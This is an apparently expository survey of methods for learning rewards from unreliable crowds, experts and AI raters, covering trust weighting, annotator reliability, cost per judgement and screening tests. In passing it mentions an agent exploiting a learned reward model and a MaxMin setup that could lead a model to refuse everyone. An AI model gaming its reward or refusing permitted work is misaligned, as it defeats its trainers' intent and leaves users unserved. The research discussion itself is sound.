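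Crowd-PrefRL requires every trainer to answer every question, which is expensive. If 15 trainers who are each right 70% of the time all judge the same pair, even a perfect pooled answer is worth only 1 on the (2p − 1)² scale. If each trainer judged a different pair, their answers would be worth 15 × 0.16 = 2.4 in total. The method therefore makes most sense when the developer needs repeated answers anyway, for instance when each run of the agent costs more than the judgements.

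### A signed trust value for each trainer

TriTrust-PBRL, the method in Hosseini and colleagues' *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, works even if no two trainers ever see the same pair. It uses the ordinary choice model, but replaces rationality with a trust value αₖ for each trainer k, which can be negative:

P(trainer k picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ(R(A) − R(B))))

The program learns the reward model and the trust values together by reducing one total penalty, or loss:

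L = −Σ ln P(the choice the trainer actually made), summed over all trainers and all their pairs

Suppose the reward model currently scores clip A one point higher than clip B. The trainer's answer then changes that gap as follows, in multiples of the step size:

| Trust value | Predicted chance of picking A | Change in the gap if the trainer picks A | Change if the trainer picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
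| 1 | 73% | +0.27 | −0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 27% | −0.73 | +0.27 |

A trainer with a trust value of 1 moves the reward model towards their own choice, one with a value of −1 moves it away from that choice, and one with a value of 0 has no influence.

The same answer also changes the trainer's trust value, which rises when the trainer picks the clip that the reward model scores higher and falls when they pick the other one. If a trainer keeps choosing the lower-scoring clip, their trust falls below zero and the method starts to reverse their answers. The trust of a trainer who guesses rises and falls about equally often, so it stays near zero.

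To make this loss work well in practice, Hosseini and colleagues rescale the trust values so that the largest always has size 1, and further reduce the influence of trainers with low trust. On a simulated walking task with two reliable trainers, two guessers and one adversarial trainer, the full method reached about 950 points. Without the further reduction, the agent levelled off at around 550, because the guessers kept disturbing the reward model. A version that gave each trainer a probability of being right, as Crowd-BT does, reached about 850 but became unstable late in training.

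### Why reliable trainers must outnumber adversarial ones

If every reward R and every trust value αₖ changes sign, the product αₖ(R(A) − R(B)) stays the same, and so does the loss. Two opposite reward models therefore fit the comparisons equally well. If a robot should open a door, the wrong model rewards it for leaving the door shut.

Hosseini and colleagues rely on the starting point to choose between the two. At first, the reward model scores everything zero and all trainers have the same positive trust, so the first update gives everyone's answers equal weight. The larger group, reliable or adversarial, sets the direction, and later updates reinforce it by raising the trust placed in trainers who agree. They call the requirement a *reliable majority*, but reliable trainers only have to outnumber adversarial ones, so three reliable trainers, two adversarial ones and five guessers would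 meet it. In the simulated pools of ten mentioned earlier, the method found the right direction in about 99% of the runs that met this condition, and its success was close to chance when the two groups were equal in size.

When adversarial trainers outweigh reliable ones and the method learns the reversed reward, the developer can't tell from the trust values. With one reliable trainer and three adversarial ones, the values separate the two groups as clearly as before, but the adversarial trainers have the positive values. A few comparisons with known answers would reveal the mistake. Hosseini and colleagues leave such outside checks to future work.

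TriTrust was also tested on three tasks with four simulated trainers, three reliable and one adversarial, who each judged separate pairs. In the task of sweeping an object into a hole, TriTrust's agent succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent that received the true reward. RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust, and PEBBLE, which gives every trainer equal weight, had a success rate near zero. On a running task, TriTrust scored about 800 and the best alternative scored 570. TriTrust's lead was smaller when the adversarial trainer was replaced with one who guessed.

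An adversarial trainer was often more useful than a guesser. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, a pool of two reliable trainers, two guessers and one adversarial trainer scored 533, while a pool of two reliable trainers and three guessers scored 263. The difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, and it was absent in one of the four pairs of pools that could be compared this way. But when adversarial trainers dominated a pool, collecting more comparisons did not improve scores as it did for other pools.

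RIME and the other filtering methods target scattered bad answers, so a trainer who reverses every answer is an unusually hard case for them, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge. It would also be useful to know how TriTrust compares with simply dropping that trainer, which would have left three reliable people in each pool. Real trainers are seldom so consistently wrong. In a simulation where the fourth trainer reversed only a quarter or half of their answers, that trainer's trust settled near zero or slightly above. The method still learned the right reward every time, but it gained little from the fourth trainer.

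### Reliability for each answer

A good trainer may still be wrong about a hard pair, so *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) estimates the reliability of each answer instead of giving each person one trust value. A small neural network takes as input who gave the answer, what other people said about the same pair and which clip the reward model currently scores higher. It outputs the probability that the answer is right, which replaces the trainer's fixed reliability in the Crowd-BT formula.

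Zhang and Kashima worked from a fixed collection of recorded games, whereas in Crowd-PrefRL and TriTrust the agent keeps producing new clips for trainers to compare. A fixed collection suits a developer who can't let a half-trained agent act, but the trainers never see the new agent's mistakes, so they can't correct a reward model that the agent has learned to exploit.

The test used recordings of four Atari games and 2,500 simulated trainers, who were right 70% of the time on average. Each trainer answered at most 20 questions, and up to ten trainers judged each pair. On Seaquest and Enduro, the agents trained with this method finished with the highest scores. On Breakout and Beam Rider, majority voting produced similar final scores but took longer to reach them.

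Zhang and Kashima got mixed results when they removed parts of the method. On Breakout, ignoring other people's answers made the agent worse, but ignoring both those answers and the reward model's predictions, which leaves essentially Crowd-BT, made it slightly better than the full method. On Seaquest, using other people's answers made little difference, while using the reward model's predictions helped a lot. Each result is an average of only three runs.

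The simulation may have hidden the method's main advantage. Each simulated trainer was equally accurate on easy and hard pairs, so the network had no differences in difficulty to learn. A fairer test would use people who are reliable on easy pairs but unreliable on hard ones.

### Language models

Similar methods can train language models. Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself so that it becomes more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the other one. The model's own probabilities then imply how strongly it prefers one answer. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use this implied preference to judge the annotators. If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of p, and the annotator's estimated reliability is η, the probability that the choice is correct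 is:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose the model assigns the annotator's chosen answer a probability of only 30%. If the annotator's reliability is 90%, w is 79%, and the model still learns mostly towards the annotator's choice. If the annotator's reliability is 60%, w is 39%, and the model learns mostly towards the opposite choice. The annotator's new reliability is the average of w over their answers.

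Cao and colleagues compared models trained with and without this step on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test in which an AI model decides whether an answer beats a reference answer. The figures are win rates after a correction for length:

| Training comparisons | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record of who answered | Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| No record of who answered | Llama 3 8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
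| 227 identified people | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| 227 identified people | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

In the first two rows, the method treated all the answers as if one person had given them, so it could only discount individual answers. The gains were similar in size in the last two rows, where it could also tell people apart. Most of the benefit may therefore come from discounting doubtful answers. Training on the 227 people's answers with a single shared reliability would test this.

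The seven-point gain in the first row also depended on setting the starting reliability to 90%. With starting values of 55%, 75% or 99%, the win rate was about 31%, less than three points above ordinary DPO.

RE-PO relies on the language model starting with reasonable preferences. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could assign high confidence to wrong answers. A model that merely favours polished answers could also make annotators look unreliable when they catch errors in those answers. A classifier trained alongside the estimates of annotators' reliability can have the same effect.

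Hosseini and colleagues describe a related method from Huang and colleagues' *Reliability-aware LLM alignment from inconsistent human feedback* (2026). The method estimates the annotators' reliability and the preference they share, then scales each change to the model by how much reliable annotators agree.

The gain from any such method depends on how unreliable the pool is. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested this on a simpler problem, ranking a fixed set of items without training an agent or a language model. Like TriTrust, their method gives each worker a reliability that can be negative. They used 250,249 real comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces looked older. Plain Bradley-Terry put 79.01% of pairs in the right order, and the new method 79.21%. On the reading-difficulty comparisons that Chen and colleagues had used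 to test Crowd-BT, the new method scored 69.6% and Crowd-BT scored 70.0% in the same test.

The face comparisons already excluded workers who failed test questions with obvious answers, so few bad workers remained to be discounted. When Shejole and colleagues added enough simulated spammers to make up 44% of the pool, the methods that estimate workers' reliability stayed well ahead, while plain Bradley-Terry deteriorated badly. For a developer who already screens trainers, reliability weighting is probably more useful as protection against a bad batch than as a regular source of better labels.

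### A real crowd that guides exploration

Another way to limit the damage from unreliable trainers is to give them less control over what the agent learns. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, used people's comparisons only to decide where a robot should explore. The developer specifies the goal, such as a kitchen with a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet all open. Trainers see two situations the robot has reached and pick the one closer to that goal. Training then repeats these steps:

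1. A neural network learns from the comparisons how close each situation seems to be to the goal.
2. The robot returns to a situation that seems close and tries random actions from there.
3. The policy learns from the recording how to reach every situation that the robot actually reached.

The third step doesn't use the trainers' opinions. If the robot opened the microwave, the recording shows one way to open a microwave, whatever they thought of it. A trainer who prefers a useless situation wastes time by sending the robot to explore the wrong place, but doesn't teach it that this situation is the goal. The robot also chooses its starting points with some randomness, so it still visits places that the trainers undervalue.

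For the kitchen task, Torne and colleagues collected 2,678 comparisons from 109 people in 13 countries, who each spent about two minutes answering on a phone or computer. Their work totalled a little over three and a half hours, which would have cost about $73 at $20 an hour. The simulated robot learned the task, and learned it better than it did from either a program that answered using a simple distance formula or 1,670 comparisons from four people. The larger crowd gave 60% more comparisons than the four people, so its greater variety may not explain the better result.

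This is one of the few tests in which a large group of real non-experts trained a single agent. The participants were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, and most had a university degree, so they were not a typical crowd. They had less reason to click at random than anonymous workers paid per answer. The task also suited non-experts, since anyone can see whether a microwave door is open.

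Torne and colleagues used simulated answers to test how errors affect the method. In a maze of four rooms, noisier answers slowed learning, but the agent still reached the goal. It also succeeded when the answers stopped partway through, although it took much longer. In two real-robot tasks, one person gave about 130 comparisons for moving objects and about 150 for drawing the letter U. These experiments show that the method works outside a simulator, but they don't test pooling.

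Methods that learn a reward from comparisons did worse in the simulated tasks. In block stacking, the exploration method succeeded, but an agent trained on a learned reward never came close to finishing. An agent trained directly on the formula used to produce the labels also failed, so bad labels were probably not the cause. The formula roughly tracked progress but was a poor objective to maximise. Human comparisons may often have the same weakness.

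The approach requires a goal that the developer can specify in advance and a program can recognise. It works for a robot's tasks in a kitchen but not for writing helpful medical answers. The approach also doesn't account for how the agent reaches the goal, so a robot that slams every door would still count as successful if it got there.

### Disagreement over values

Reliability weighting treats trainers who disagree with the rest as mistaken, but they may want something different. Suppose 70 trainers prefer short answers and 30 prefer detailed ones, and most pairs differ mainly in length. An ordinary reward model would learn a moderate preference for short answers, scoring them about 0.85 points higher, to match the 70% of votes in their favour. TriTrust would probably give the 30 negative trust and count their votes for detail as votes for brevity. This would make the pool look unanimous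 and leave the 30 worse off than if they had not answered.

Hosseini and colleagues warn that assigning negative trust to a trainer who persistently disagrees with others is appropriate only when trainers share an underlying objective, and that reversing that trainer's comparisons could otherwise override a valid preference.

Spectral weights can reveal such a group before anyone reverses its votes. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 trainers judging a one-legged robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, a weight of roughly zero separated the two groups. In a crowd of 150, split 110 to 40, a standard clustering program found two groups from the weights alone. Pooling each group's answers separately gave labels that were wrong for about 1% of pairs in the smaller group and none in the larger.

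After more training, both groups picked the same clips, because the robot had learned both to move faster and to jump higher, and the clips that showed one also showed the other. A developer who looks for minority views only in clips from a well-trained agent could therefore miss a conflict that would matter in other situations.

The weights also don't show why a group disagrees. Parisi and colleagues had used the same pattern to detect what they called a cartel, a small group trying to push the result away from the truth. Forty people could produce similar weights whether they had a different goal or had misread the instructions. Questions with factual answers can help distinguish the two cases. If the forty answer these as accurately as everyone else, their disagreement elsewhere is more likely to reflect a different goal.

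A developer who decides that the disagreement is legitimate can represent it in several ways. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell's *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range shows that an answer divides people, even if its average score is high. According to *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the method also identifies hidden contexts, meaning things that affect people's choices but are missing from the data, such as whether the person asking is a beginner.

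Poddar and colleagues (2024) learn rewards for individual users. Chhan and colleagues estimate that this requires 7,500 pairs per user, which would cost $16,200 per person at the earlier price of $2.16 for an easy comparison. Chakraborty and colleagues' *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead trains one model to do as well as possible for the people it serves worst. Suppose one answer is worth 3 points to 60% of people and −3 to the rest, and another is worth 0.5 to everyone. The first has the higher average, 0.6, but MaxMin would choose the second because its worst result is 0.5 instead of −3.

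Protecting the worst-served group is a choice about values, and it can give a small group a lot of power. If one group dislikes every answer except a refusal, the model may refuse everyone. Chhan and colleagues would rather learn a separate reward for each group and let the developer or the users decide how to balance them. They haven't yet tested how to do this during training, and their groups were simulated. Real people's views may not divide as neatly, since someone can side with the majority on the length of answers and with a minority on their tone.

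## Choosing between experts, non-experts and AI raters

Before pooling trainers' answers, a developer with a fixed budget has to decide whom to ask. The options now include *AI raters*, AI models that give judgements in place of people. The most accurate trainer the developer can afford isn't always the most informative one.

### Learning from a trainer's mistakes

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less rational trainer can be more informative, because the rate of mistakes shows how large a difference in quality is. Suppose a developer can ask one of two trainers to compare answers A and B. The accurate trainer has a rationality β of 50 and practically never errs, while the noisy trainer has a β of 1. The developer starts out thinking that two possibilities are equally likely:

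| What the developer wants to know | After one answer from the accurate trainer | After one answer from the noisy trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Is A one point better than B, or one point worse? | practically certain | 73% sure |
| A is better, but by 0.5 points or by 3? | still 50–50 | 89% sure of 0.5 if the trainer picks B, 60% sure of 3 if the trainer picks A |

The accurate trainer picks A whether the gap is 0.5 or 3, so we can't infer the size of the gap from that answer. The noisy trainer picks B 38% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and only 5% of the time when it is 3, so a vote for B is strong evidence that the gap is small.

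Barnett and colleagues' method keeps a probability for every possible reward function. Before each question, it calculates the expected error in these probabilities after an answer from each trainer, then picks the trainer whose answer should leave the smallest error. They tested it on a simulated restaurant recommender with 21 simulated trainers, whose rationality (β) ranged from 0 to 4. After 100 questions, its estimates were better than those from always asking the most rational trainer. The method tended to pick high-β trainers first, whose answers showed which features people like, and then lower-β trainers, whose answers showed how much people like them.

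Some of this gain may have no practical use. A perfectly rational trainer who compares enough different restaurants can reveal that cleanliness matters twice as much as spiciness, but not the overall scale of the two numbers. Doubling both wouldn't change which restaurant is best. Barnett and colleagues measured errors in the numbers, not the quality of the recommendations.

The method also requires knowing each trainer's β, because comparisons alone can't separate it from the size of the gap. And the mistakes have to follow the choice model, becoming rarer as the gap grows. If someone clicks at random on a quarter of all pairs, the resulting mistakes give no information about the gap. The model also doesn't cover a trainer who misunderstands how the agent's environment works. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) point out in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*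 that standard methods can treat such a false belief as a preference.

I would not hire careless people on the strength of this result.

A developer who mainly needs to know which answer is better should still prefer accurate trainers. A developer who needs to know how much better it is can ask trainers to rate the difference on a five-step scale, although people use scales less consistently.

### Deciding when to ask, and whom

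Barnett and colleagues' method asks a question at every step and ignores what the answer costs. Active Teacher Selection, which Freedman and colleagues present in the 2026 journal version of their work, takes account of price and also decides when to ask. They call the underlying problem a *hidden utility bandit*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. At each step the agent does one of two things:

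- It pulls an arm, which produces an item. The agent collects the item's value but can't see it.
- It pays a trainer to compare two randomly chosen items, and collects nothing that turn.

In the paper-recommendation problem, the arms are conferences and the items are types of paper. Suppose applied papers are worth 8 points to a student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. A conference with 80% applied and 20% theory papers then averages 6.6 points, and one with 20% applied and 80% benchmark papers averages 5.6. If applied papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2. The best conference would change even though the student would still rank the three types in the same order, so the size of the gaps between their values matters here.

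The agent keeps several plausible guesses about the values and about each conference's mix of papers. It simulates many sequences of future actions under these guesses and takes the action with the best average result. It therefore pays for an answer only when the answer is likely to improve later recommendations by more than it costs.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of the problem 25 times each, for 1,000 steps. Active Teacher Selection collected more reward and estimated the papers' values more accurately than methods that gathered answers for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped. It typically failed to find the best conference when it controlled only the timing of queries and a random professor answered. When professors charged more, it queried them less often and took longer to find the best conference.

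The comparison with fixed schedules was rather unfair because those methods relied on the middle of the three professors, who does barely better than chance. Freedman and colleagues didn't test a fixed schedule with the reliable professor, so much of the advantage may come from asking a better person and not from planning. The problem is also a poor test of whether noisy trainers reveal the size of a gap. The middle professor prefers applied to benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if the gap is 3 points and 50.25% if it is 1 point, and even after 10,000 answers the standard error would be as large as that difference.

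In the second test, the "trainers" were COVID-19 tests and the arms were two vaccines and no vaccine.

| Test | Rationality (β) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | $1.20 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | $42 |
| PCR test | 2.54 | $62 |

Active Teacher Selection identified the better vaccine with few tests. A program that picked arms at random and never tested anyone collected slightly more reward, but it never learned which vaccine worked. Freedman and colleagues attribute this to the cost of testing. The turn used up by each test was probably more important, since the model deducted 0.31 points for a PCR test, while a random arm was worth about 6. The model exaggerates how much an agent loses by asking, because a real trial can vaccinate and test on the same day, and an agent can often keep working while it waits for an answer.

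Unlike Barnett and colleagues, Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β. Every trainer judges the same pair repeatedly, and if a trainer picks the worse option with probability P, the estimate is:

ln(1/P − 1)

Someone who picks the worse option 27% of the time gets 1.0 and someone who picks it 12% of the time gets 2.0, so the second person is twice as rational. A developer who knows the gap between the options can then calculate the true β values. In a simulation with two trainers, the mean squared error was 0.061 on a scale where the better trainer had a value of 1. The typical error was therefore about 0.25, so the estimates are accurate enough to separate a good trainer from a useless one but not to rank several good ones. Real people would also remember the pair and repeat their first answer, so a developer would need many different pairs with similar gaps.

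All of this comes from a very small simulation with three items, three arms and three trainers. The agent tracks its beliefs over a short list of possible values, which is impossible for a reward model with billions of weights. Freedman and colleagues suggest approximations for larger models but haven't tested them.

### Skill that varies by subject

A physician may be excellent on drug interactions but no better than anyone else on tax. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on both the trainer and the pair being compared. They simulated four trainers, each of whom specialised in a different region of an agent's possible behaviour and was close to guessing outside it. They then trained agents on two simple control tasks with PEBBLE, which normally treats all trainers alike.

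| Who judges each pair, and how the program picks pairs | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random trainer, pairs the reward model is unsure about | 396 | 259 |
| Best trainer for the pair, pairs the reward model is unsure about | 756 | 890 |
| Best trainer for the pair, two similar clips | 580 | 950 |
| Best trainer for the pair, a mixture of both rules | 794 | 939 |

Matching the pair to the right specialist made a large difference, especially for walking. The differences between the last three rows are less reliable because each score averages only five runs, and on the pole task the runs varied by 200 to 330 points.

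Similar clips are worth trying because some pairs require more than one speciality to judge. If one run of an office agent contains a tax error and another contains a badly drafted contract, an accountant can't judge the contract, nor a lawyer the tax. A developer can avoid such pairs by comparing tax work with tax work, but then has to decide separately how much each kind of error matters.

The program in this experiment knew every trainer's β for every pair, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is impossible with real people. A developer can still do a rough version with an accuracy estimate for each person in each subject. Suppose one trainer is right 90% of the time on medicine and 60% on law, and another is the reverse. By the (2p − 1)² rule, an average judgement is worth 0.64 if every question goes to the stronger trainer and 0.34 if questions are assigned at random, so matching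 nearly doubles the information for the same money. However, every extra subject leaves fewer test items per estimate.

### What AI raters cost and how well they judge

For the practitioners interviewed in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), choosing between experts, crowdworkers and AI was by far the biggest decision in managing annotators. Most said that cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. Some found that AI raters made fewer errors than people but that the AI's errors were harder to explain.

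Price is rarely the obstacle with AI raters. Comparing two answers of 1,000 words each takes roughly 3,000 tokens. At $3 to $15 per million tokens, the range used earlier for agents' runs, that costs between one and five cents. Reading an agent's transcript of half a million tokens would cost $1.50 to $7.50, against $3,500 for an expert who reads every word. (These are illustrative token prices, and a model that reasons at length before answering costs more.)

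Dividing each price by (2p − 1)² gives the cost of the same amount of information from each source, if errors are independent. The accuracies here are assumptions:

| Source | Price per judgement | Accuracy | Price divided by (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | $91.67 | 90% | $143 |
| Non-expert, 15 minutes | $10.41 | 70% | $65 |
| AI rater | $0.045 | 60% | $1.13 |

Under this rule, the AI rater would still be the best choice at an accuracy of 52%, with a price of $28. This suggests that the rule fails here, because a single model's errors are far from independent. In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, cheap labels from a small language model stopped adding value once the budget was large.

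Whether to use an AI rater depends on how often it is right, and on which items. AI raters have a decent record on everyday material. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a reward model trained only on labels from GPT-4o, now an old model, matched the reference labels on 74.7% of chatbot answers and 78.8% of summaries.

AI raters do much worse at judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two scored near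 chance and one scored below it.

If two equally good experts agree 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each expert is right about 87% of the time and the best model about 64%. One expert judgement would then be worth about seven of the model's. Wang's result suggests that a developer can't assume a newer model is a better judge, even if it is better at nearly everything else.

### Marking schemes that AI raters apply

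HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025), a test of medical answers, is a well-known example of the marking schemes described earlier. These schemes depend on experts being able to put their standards into words.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in law. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. Then 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience either scored answers, using a scheme that legal experts had written for each task, or compared pairs of answers.

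| | Marking scheme | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| How often the better answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Value of the time at $125 an hour | $9.85 | $4.00 |
| Value of the time at $1,000 an hour | $79 | $32 |

(Yang and colleagues valued lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour and lawyers from a data supplier at $125. Many of the former worked for free.)

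The schemes were slower and hardly better than chance. On about three-quarters of the criteria, the better and worse answers got the same number of points. The lawyers may have recognised qualities that the schemes didn't list, such as good strategic judgement.

The comparisons may have done well partly because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the worse answers to make them the longer ones, and had lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that holds for the full sample, the remaining advantage would put comparisons at about 56%, close to the marking schemes. Favoring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, since a thorough legal answer has to cover more exceptions. But two minutes is not long to compare two pieces of legal work, and some lawyers may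 have used length as a shortcut.

AI raters had the same difficulty with the schemes. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested did better with comparisons. GPT-5.4's ranking of the three quality levels correlated with the lawyers' ranking at an average of 0.200 using schemes and 0.375 using comparisons. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.242 and 0.611. The smaller model's lead may mean little, because a ranking of three levels is a crude measure, but neither model could replace the lawyers. GPT-5.4 struggled with schemes partly because it deducted so many points for faults in the better answers that it cancelled out the credit for their strengths. Ignoring the deductions improved its results considerably.

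Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on either kind of judgement, but they cite studies in which training on marking schemes worked better than the alternatives for instruction following, medicine and science. A marking scheme probably works well when an expert can list the facts an answer must contain, and badly when quality depends on how the parts fit together. Unlike a bare preference, it also shows which criterion an answer failed.

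### Sending only the hard items to people

Another way to combine sources is to let an AI rater handle the easy pairs and pay people for the rest. Xu and colleagues' method works in rounds:

1. An AI rater labels every pair, and a reward model learns from the labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. If it strongly agrees with a label, the label is probably right.
3. The program reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. People judge the next most doubtful pairs.
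4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each copied four times, and from the AI labels that look safest. The program leaves out most of the doubtful ones.

With human labels for 6% of the chatbot pairs and 7% of the summary pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% and from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then used the method's labels to train language models, and an AI judge compared these with a model that had only imitated example answers:

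| Source of labels | Win rate, chatbot answers | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling 6–7% at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling the most doubtful 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People label everything | 55.7% | 60.2% |

How the program used the human labels mattered as much as which pairs people judged. In a test on the chatbot data with a weaker AI rater, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the copying and the removal of doubtful labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%.

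But the saving in practice is probably smaller. The "human" answers in this experiment were existing labels from public data sets. Xu and colleagues had first trained a reward model on all of these labels and reversed the ones it disagreed with, 25% for the chatbot answers and 20% for the summaries. They did this because the data sets contain many mistakes, and models trained on the corrected labels performed better. However, the supposed 6% of human effort therefore relied on corrections learned from all the labels. The simulated people also made no mistakes on the hard pairs, where real people make the most.

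The cost also depends on who can judge the hard pairs. Having non-experts label all 161,000 comparisons in the chatbot data would cost about $348,000, at $2.16 each. Having them label only 6% would cost about $21,000. But if that 6% needed a physician, at $91.67 each, it would cost about $886,000, more than having non-experts label everything.

An AI rater can also be wrong with high confidence, and no person will then see the pair. Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data, which would catch a gross misunderstanding but not an error on one type of question. *CropReward* (2026), a project on cropping photographs, is more cautious. People give every final label, and the AI raters' votes only determine how many people label each pair. Five AI raters judge each of 106,995 pairs. Two people label the pair if all five agree, four if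 one disagrees, and six if the vote is closer. If the people disagree, another person reviews the pair. This costs far more than Xu and colleagues' method, but it lets two people overrule five AI raters that share a mistake.

### A small expert set beside a large cheap one

Experts can also correct the results of a cheap rater by relabelling only a sample of its work. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new agent beats the old one. An AI rater judges 10,000 pairs and prefers the new agent in 60%. Experts judge 400 of these pairs, drawn at random, and prefer it in 54%. The AI rater preferred it in 63% of the same 400, three points more than in the full set, so the sample apparently favoured the new agent slightly. The developer therefore lowers the experts' figure by most of those three points, to about 52%.

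Statisticians call this use of a cheap measurement a *control variate*. It works even if the AI rater is badly biased, because the experts' answers set the level and the AI rater's answers only correct for the luck of the draw. If the two options win about equally often and the AI labels are plentiful, the share of expert labels saved is (2a − 1)², where a is how often the AI rater and the experts agree:

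| Agreement with experts | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 64% |

An AI rater that agrees with experts 60% of the time, like the best model in *TASTE*, would therefore save almost nothing.

Some pairs can be more likely than others to go to an expert. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) sets each pair's chance of going to a person based on what the label costs and on an AI rater's prediction of the answer. The developer knows these chances and can correct the final estimate for them, for example by counting a pair with a one-in-ten chance of selection ten times. This correction would be impossible if the developer simply picked the hardest pairs.

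These corrections give a better average, but they don't repair the individual labels that an agent learns from. Repairing those requires a better AI rater. *HaPRL* (2026) trains an agent to search images. One person answered 1,104 questions in an interface that recorded the search, and an AI rater compares each of the agent's attempts with the person's record for the same question. Every training run reuses the same records. In a faster version, the person only draws a box around the evidence, which takes about ten seconds per question, or three hours for the whole set.

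Asking experts for their reasons takes more of their time. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which trains AI raters to imitate particular people, timed 21 evaluators as they judged chatbot answers. A judgement took just under a minute, and explaining it afterwards took about another five minutes. However, the explanations were the most useful material for imitating a person.

A developer with $10,000 for comparisons of answers about drugs could start by having the AI rater label 10,000 pairs for about $450. To check those labels, the developer could buy 50 physician judgements on random pairs for about $4,580, leaving roughly $4,970. If the AI rater matched the physicians on 41 of the 50, it would be doing as well as a second physician, since two people who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs. The developer could then spend the rest on about 54 physician judgements of the most doubtful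 pairs. If the AI rater matched the physicians on only 30, the developer should probably discard its labels. The remaining money would buy about 477 non-expert judgements, which at 70% accuracy carry about twice as much information as 54 from physicians, provided the non-experts don't share the same mistakes. With only 50 test pairs, the margin of error on a 60% match is about 14 points, so if the result fell between 30 and 41 matches, the developer should buy more physician judgements before committing the rest.

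## Hiring, paying and checking a large pool

The calculations so far assume a ready supply of non-experts who are right 70% of the time. In practice, a developer has to find these people among applicants of unknown skill, teach them the task and notice when they stop trying. The largest pools are hard to supervise closely. Some projects for OpenAI have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

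### Screening applicants

The usual first step is a test made of items whose answers the developer already knows. A short test separates people badly. With pass marks between 60% and 70%, applicants would do as follows:

| Test questions | Pass mark | Guessers who pass | 70% trainers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 65% |
| 20 | 13 | 13% | 77% |
| 50 | 31 | 6% | 92% |
| 100 | 60 | 3% | 99% |

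About 50 questions are therefore enough for reasonable confidence. The developer can ask fewer by stopping early. Each right answer multiplies the odds that an applicant is a 70% trainer rather than a guesser by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A developer who accepts people at odds of 18 to 1 and rejects them at about 1 to 10 needs 25 to 30 questions on average, with similar error rates.

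The answer key also has to be right. If it comes from one physician who is right 90% of the time, a trainer who is right 70% of the time will match it on only 66% of questions. The margin over guessing falls from 20 points to 16, so the test needs about 1.6 times as many questions. Using only questions on which two or three experts agree is probably better.

Suppose that a third of applicants guess and the rest are right 70% of the time. If the developer hires everyone, the average judgement is right 63% of the time and, by the (2p − 1)² rule, is worth 0.071. If 100 applicants take a 50-question test, 61 of the 67 capable people and 2 of the 33 guessers pass. Hiring only those who pass raises the value to 0.150, which roughly doubles the information in each judgement. Because some applicants fail, the developer pays for about 79 test answers per person hired, so the test is worth its cost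 once each hire provides more than about 70 judgements.

Passing a qualification test shows only what someone can do when they are trying. In courses where students mark one another's work, for example, they may take great care over the assignments that qualify them as markers and much less over the ones that follow. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, credit David Evans of the online university Udacity with raising this problem.

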